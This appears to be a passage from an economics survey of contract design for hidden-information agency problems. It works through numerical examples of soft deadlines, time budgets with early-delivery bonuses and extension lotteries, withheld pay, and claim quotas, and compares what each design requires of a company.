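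If the company can check the first stage, it no longer has to rely on the group's report, but Kim (2025) finds that it must still commit to a deadline to keep the agent working. An agent may also misreport in the opposite direction, hiding a breakthrough because it prefers things as they are. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Screening for breakthroughs*, show that the best way to get prompt disclosure from such an agent is a single deadline in an important special case and a graduated series of deadlines in general.

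### Setbacks that may not have happened

In Green and Taylor's model, the group can't lose progress once it has made it. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024) consider an agent, a contractor, whose work can suffer a setback at any time. Only the contractor sees the setbacks. It can invent one to explain the time it spent diverting the company's money. It can also hide a real one, divert money for a few months and then report the setback as if it had just happened.

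Suppose a project needs a full year of work without a setback, and any setback wipes out all progress. Setbacks occur at random, on average once every two years of work. The project costs 2 a year to run and is worth 8 when finished. Diverted money is again worth 1 a year to the contractor.

The best contract gives the contractor a time budget, here about 18 months. On delivery, it pays a fixed fee of about 1.3 and a bonus of 1 for each year left in the budget. A contractor who finishes in one year without a setback has about six months left and gets about 1.8.

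If the contractor reports a setback with at least a year left, the company does nothing, because there is still time to finish. With less than a year left, the contractor can't finish in time, so the company randomly chooses whether to extend the deadline or cancel the project. The chance of an extension equals the time left divided by the time needed. With nine months left, there is a one-quarter chance that the company cancels the project. Otherwise, it gives the contractor a full year to finish.

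The early-delivery bonus removes the gain from inventing setbacks. A contractor who diverts money for three months and then blames a setback gains 0.25 but uses up three months of the budget, which are also worth 0.25.

The lottery removes the gain from hiding real setbacks. A one-year extension is worth 1 to the contractor, and reporting a setback with nine months left gives it a three-quarters chance of an extension, which is worth 0.75. If the contractor hides the setback for three months, it diverts 0.25, but its chance of an extension falls to one-half, which is worth 0.5, so the total is still 0.75.

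Simpler rules do worse than the lottery. If the company kept to a fixed deadline, a contractor with a late setback would have no chance of finishing, so it would hide the setback and divert the remaining money. If the company always granted an extension, the contractor could report setbacks forever. If the company cancelled after every late setback and paid the contractor 0.75 for the nine months left, the contractor would stay honest, but every such project would end. The lottery gives the contractor the same 0.75 on average and keeps three out of four of these projects going.

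In this example, a company that could see the work would expect to gain 5.4. Under the contract it expects about 3.3, the contractor gets 1.5, and the company cancels about 11% of projects. A project can receive an extension after each of several late setbacks, so there is no limit to how far it may overrun before the company cancels it.

In their 2022 draft, Feng and colleagues mention the FBI's virtual case file, a software project that the bureau canceled in 2005 after spending $170 million and getting little for it. They argue that such outcomes are partly an unavoidable result of managing projects well when only the contractor sees the work. In their model, a good contract can end this way. But bad contracts also lead to overruns and cancellations, so a failed project is not evidence that its sponsor managed it well.

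Rewards for finishing early also appear in related work. In Madsen's *Designing Deadlines* (2022), an expert who wants to keep his job advises a company on when to end a project. The best contract combines a deadline with payments that fall as the deadline approaches. In an experiment, Lorko, Servatka and Zhang found that paying planners for both accurate estimates and quick completion led to shorter schedules and faster work, without making the schedules less accurate.

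### If the company cannot commit to a lottery

The lottery is the hardest part of this contract to honor. After a late setback in the example, the company would expect to gain about 3.2 by granting another year and nothing by canceling, so it would like to extend every time. An outsider can't easily check whether it drew the lots fairly. But if the contractor expects an extension every time, it will report setbacks forever.

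Feng and colleagues' *Supplement to "Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns"* (2024) describes two solutions, both of which make the extension worth nothing to the company. The company then has no reason to prefer extending to canceling, so it is willing to choose between them at random, with the right probabilities.

One way is to make the extension very long. In the example, an extension of about 5.4 years would leave the company with an expected gain of zero. After a setback with nine months left, the contractor would have a 14% chance of getting this extension, and that chance is again worth 0.75 to the contractor.

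The other way keeps the extension at one year but lets the contractor quit immediately with a severance payment of 1. The contractor is indifferent between quitting and working, so it can choose at random. If it quits 71% of the time, the company's gain from the projects that continue just covers the severance payments.

Either way, the company's expected gain from the whole project falls from about 3.3 to 3.0. Its best initial time budget rises from 18 to 24 months, because a longer budget makes a late setback less likely. The contractor therefore benefits from the company's weaker commitment, and its expected gain rises from 1.5 to 2.

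The company must still be able to commit to canceling a project whose time has run out. Feng and colleagues note that no contract in their setting would hold if the two sides could renegotiate freely, because when it came time to cancel, both would prefer to continue the project.

### Pay held back as a deposit

A company could discourage misconduct by taking a deposit from the agent and keeping it if the agent broke the rules, but most employees can't or won't pay one. In Liu (2026), *Dynamic Reward Design*, the company holds back wages instead, and the agent loses them if they stop working.

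In Liu's model, the agent can work in each of three periods. Work is worth 2 to the company. The agent's cost of working is drawn afresh each period and is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. Only the agent knows this cost, but the company can see whether the agent works.

If the company treats each period separately, its best wage is 1.5. The agent then works only when the cost is below 1.5, which is half the time, and the company earns 0.75 over the three periods. To ensure that the agent always works, the company would have to pay 2 each period and would earn nothing.

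Now suppose the company pays 5 at the end to an agent who has worked in all three periods, and nothing otherwise. In period 1, an agent with the highest cost spends 2 now and expects to spend 1.5 in each later period, so 5 is just enough. In period 3, an agent who has already worked twice will work even at a cost of 2, because the whole payment is at stake. The work is worth 6 to the company, so the company keeps 1.

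The best contract that leaves nothing to chance does slightly better by also letting the agent start later:

| Periods worked | Payment at the end |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.82 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.76 |
| 3 only | 1.14 |
| Any other pattern | 0 |

The company now earns 1.01 on average. Nearly all of the improvement over 0.75 comes from holding back the pay rather than from the choice of starting dates. The withheld pay also discourages quitting in every later period, so holding it back is more useful in longer relationships. With 20 periods, the all-or-nothing contract would earn the company 9.5 of the 10 it could earn if it knew the costs.

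Liu shows that the company can start paying the average cost of 1.5 from the second period of work, as long as it holds back the payment for the first period until the end. In the all-or-nothing contract, that means holding back 2 of the 5. This helps employees who can't wait years for their salary, a difficulty the model leaves out.

However, Liu's agent hides the cost of working, not its progress, so the contract doesn't stop a research group from working every day and filing false reports. Held-back pay can discourage false reports only if the company later finds out whether they were true, as in the earlier example where an agent caught lying lost all future payments. Zhao studies a company that can't see when a project succeeds and gets only imperfect evidence after the agent stops working. The best contract there has a deadline. Some payments come before it to make the agent report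 truthfully, and others come long after it, once the evidence is in, to keep the agent working.

*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix, Sadzik and Sannikov, 2012) applies deferred pay to a chief executive who can temporarily inflate the company's earnings. The company puts the executive's pay into an account of cash and company shares and releases it gradually. As the share price changes, the company adjusts the mix so that the executive always holds enough shares to have a reason to work.

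The gradual release discourages manipulation. Suppose an executive can add 10 to this year's profit by reducing next year's by 12. If the shares can be sold this year, the executive gains from the 10 and avoids the loss. If they can't be sold until the year after next, the executive bears a share of the net loss of 2. An executive about to retire could leave before the loss appears, so the account has to stay partly locked after retirement. The company also doesn't have to recover money it has already paid out, as it would with a clawback.

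### Limits on how often a claim may be made

When a decision can't involve payments, a company can instead set a quota, which limits how often the agent can make a claim. If the agent makes a false claim now, it has one fewer available for a true claim later. For example, a teacher whose compulsory grading curve allows only five top grades has a reason to save them for the best work.

Suppose a company can lend its research group a specialist in each of four years. The company gains 1 from a loan if the group is behind and loses 1 if the group is on schedule. The group gains 3 from a loan if it is behind and 1 if it is on schedule. Each year the group has a one-half chance of being behind, independent of other years. Without a quota, every year the group says it is behind, so on average half of the loans are wasted and the company gains nothing.

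Now the company requires the group to report "behind" in exactly two of the four years. The group reports honestly whenever the quota leaves it a choice. When it is on schedule, it loses nothing by saving a "behind" report for a later year, because the specialist will be worth at least as much to it then. When it is behind, it has no reason to wait, because the specialist can't be worth more to it in any later year.

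The quota forces some false reports. A group that has used both claims and falls behind a third time has to report that it is on schedule. A group that reaches year 3 with both claims unused has to report that it is behind in years 3 and 4, even if it is on schedule. On average, 0.75 of the four reports are false, or 19%. The share would be 10% with 16 reports and a quota of eight, and 4% with 100 reports and a quota of 50.

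Jackson and Sonnenschein established the general result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). As the number of similar, independent decisions grows, the true frequencies approach the expected ones, and a quota forces fewer mistakes. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) note in *Linking Mechanisms* that, with enough decisions, quotas can achieve the same results as separate rules with payments.

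Five annual reports are too few for this. The quota also depends on what the company believes about the group's work:

| Situation over four years | Company's average gain |
|---|---|
| The company can see the true state | 2 |
| No quota | 0 |
| Quota of two, years independent | 1.25 |
| Quota of two, 80% chance each year that the state stays the same | 0.66 |
| Quota of two, state never changes | 0 |
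| Quota of two, years independent, group behind only a quarter of the time | −0.11 |

If the state never changes, a group that is behind in year 1 is behind in all four years but can say so only twice. A group that is always on schedule has to claim falsely that it is behind twice. Both kinds of group get exactly two loans, so the company learns nothing from the reports.

In the last row, the company has overestimated how often the group falls behind. The quota still does better than letting the group ask freely, which would lose the company 2, but it does worse than never sending the specialist. More reports wouldn't help, because a group that is behind in 25 out of 100 cases and has a quota of 50 has to make 25 false claims.

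Ball and Kattwinkel's *Quota Mechanisms* (2023) puts an upper limit on the errors a quota can cause when the number of decisions is finite, and shows that no other rule without payments can guarantee smaller errors. A company that can't use payments therefore can't get a better guarantee by switching to another rule. The paper also measures the harm caused by estimating the frequencies wrongly.

A quota requires much less knowledge of what the agent wants. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that quotas remain the best choice for a decision-maker who is unsure of an adviser's aims and what information the adviser can provide. But *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) shows that much depends on knowing how often each state occurs. Its principal knows the agent's preferences but not how likely each state is or how the states of different decisions are related. If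 the principal judges each rule by its worst possible result, and the decisions are sufficiently alike, linking them is no better than treating each one separately.

In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), Guo and Hörner study a principal who decides each period whether to give an agent a good. Only the agent knows the good's value, which is either high or low and tends to persist. The best rule gives the agent a budget of claims and adjusts it according to how the agent uses them. But the decisions get worse over time, and eventually the agent may get the good every time or never again, whatever its value. The principal can achieve less when the value is more persistent.

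### What each design requires

| Design | What the company must be willing to do | What it must know in advance | What it must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deadline and probation | End at random some projects that are worth finishing | How fast breakthroughs come and what diverted money is worth to the group | The finished project |
| Time budget and early-delivery bonus | Cancel some projects at random after late setbacks | How often setbacks occur and how long the work takes without one | The finished project |
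| Pay held back | Refuse all held-back pay after one missed period, and pay in full otherwise | How much the cost of working varies | Whether the agent worked or, for reports, whether they were true |
| Quota | Refuse help to a group that needs it but has no claims left | How often each state occurs and how long it lasts | Only the reports |

Every design requires the company to do something that will look wasteful at the time. In the first example, a project on probation is still worth about 2.2 to the company when the company ends it. A manager who makes an exception for a promising team saves that amount once, but other teams then learn that admitting to no progress carries little risk, and they can divert money while on probation. If the company holds back pay, then by the last period it has received most of the work and still owes nearly all of the money, so it gains by finding a reason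 not to pay. An agent who foresees this will want to be paid as the work goes along.

These contracts also require accurate knowledge, because the cheapest ones leave the agent exactly indifferent between honesty and lying. Suppose the first breakthrough in the research example takes two years on average instead of the assumed one. Honest work is then worth only 1.07 to a group on probation, while diverting the money is still worth 1.5. The company can guard against such errors by offering larger rewards than the formulas require, but then it pays more to every group, including those that would have been honest anyway.

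All four designs work better with an agent who stays. A team leader who plans to leave after two years will use both claims allowed by a four-year quota before then, whether or not the team is behind, and won't care about a reward for finishing in year 4. Held-back pay gives people a reason to stay, but it won't influence someone who has already decided to leave.

A quota is the weakest of these designs for a research group that files five annual reports on one project, because there are few reports and the group's state tends to persist. The soft deadline and the time budget work better because everybody can see whether the product launches. But if the group could launch an unfinished product that looked finished, it could collect its reward for a false report of completion, so the company would have to hold back part of the payment until customers had used the product.
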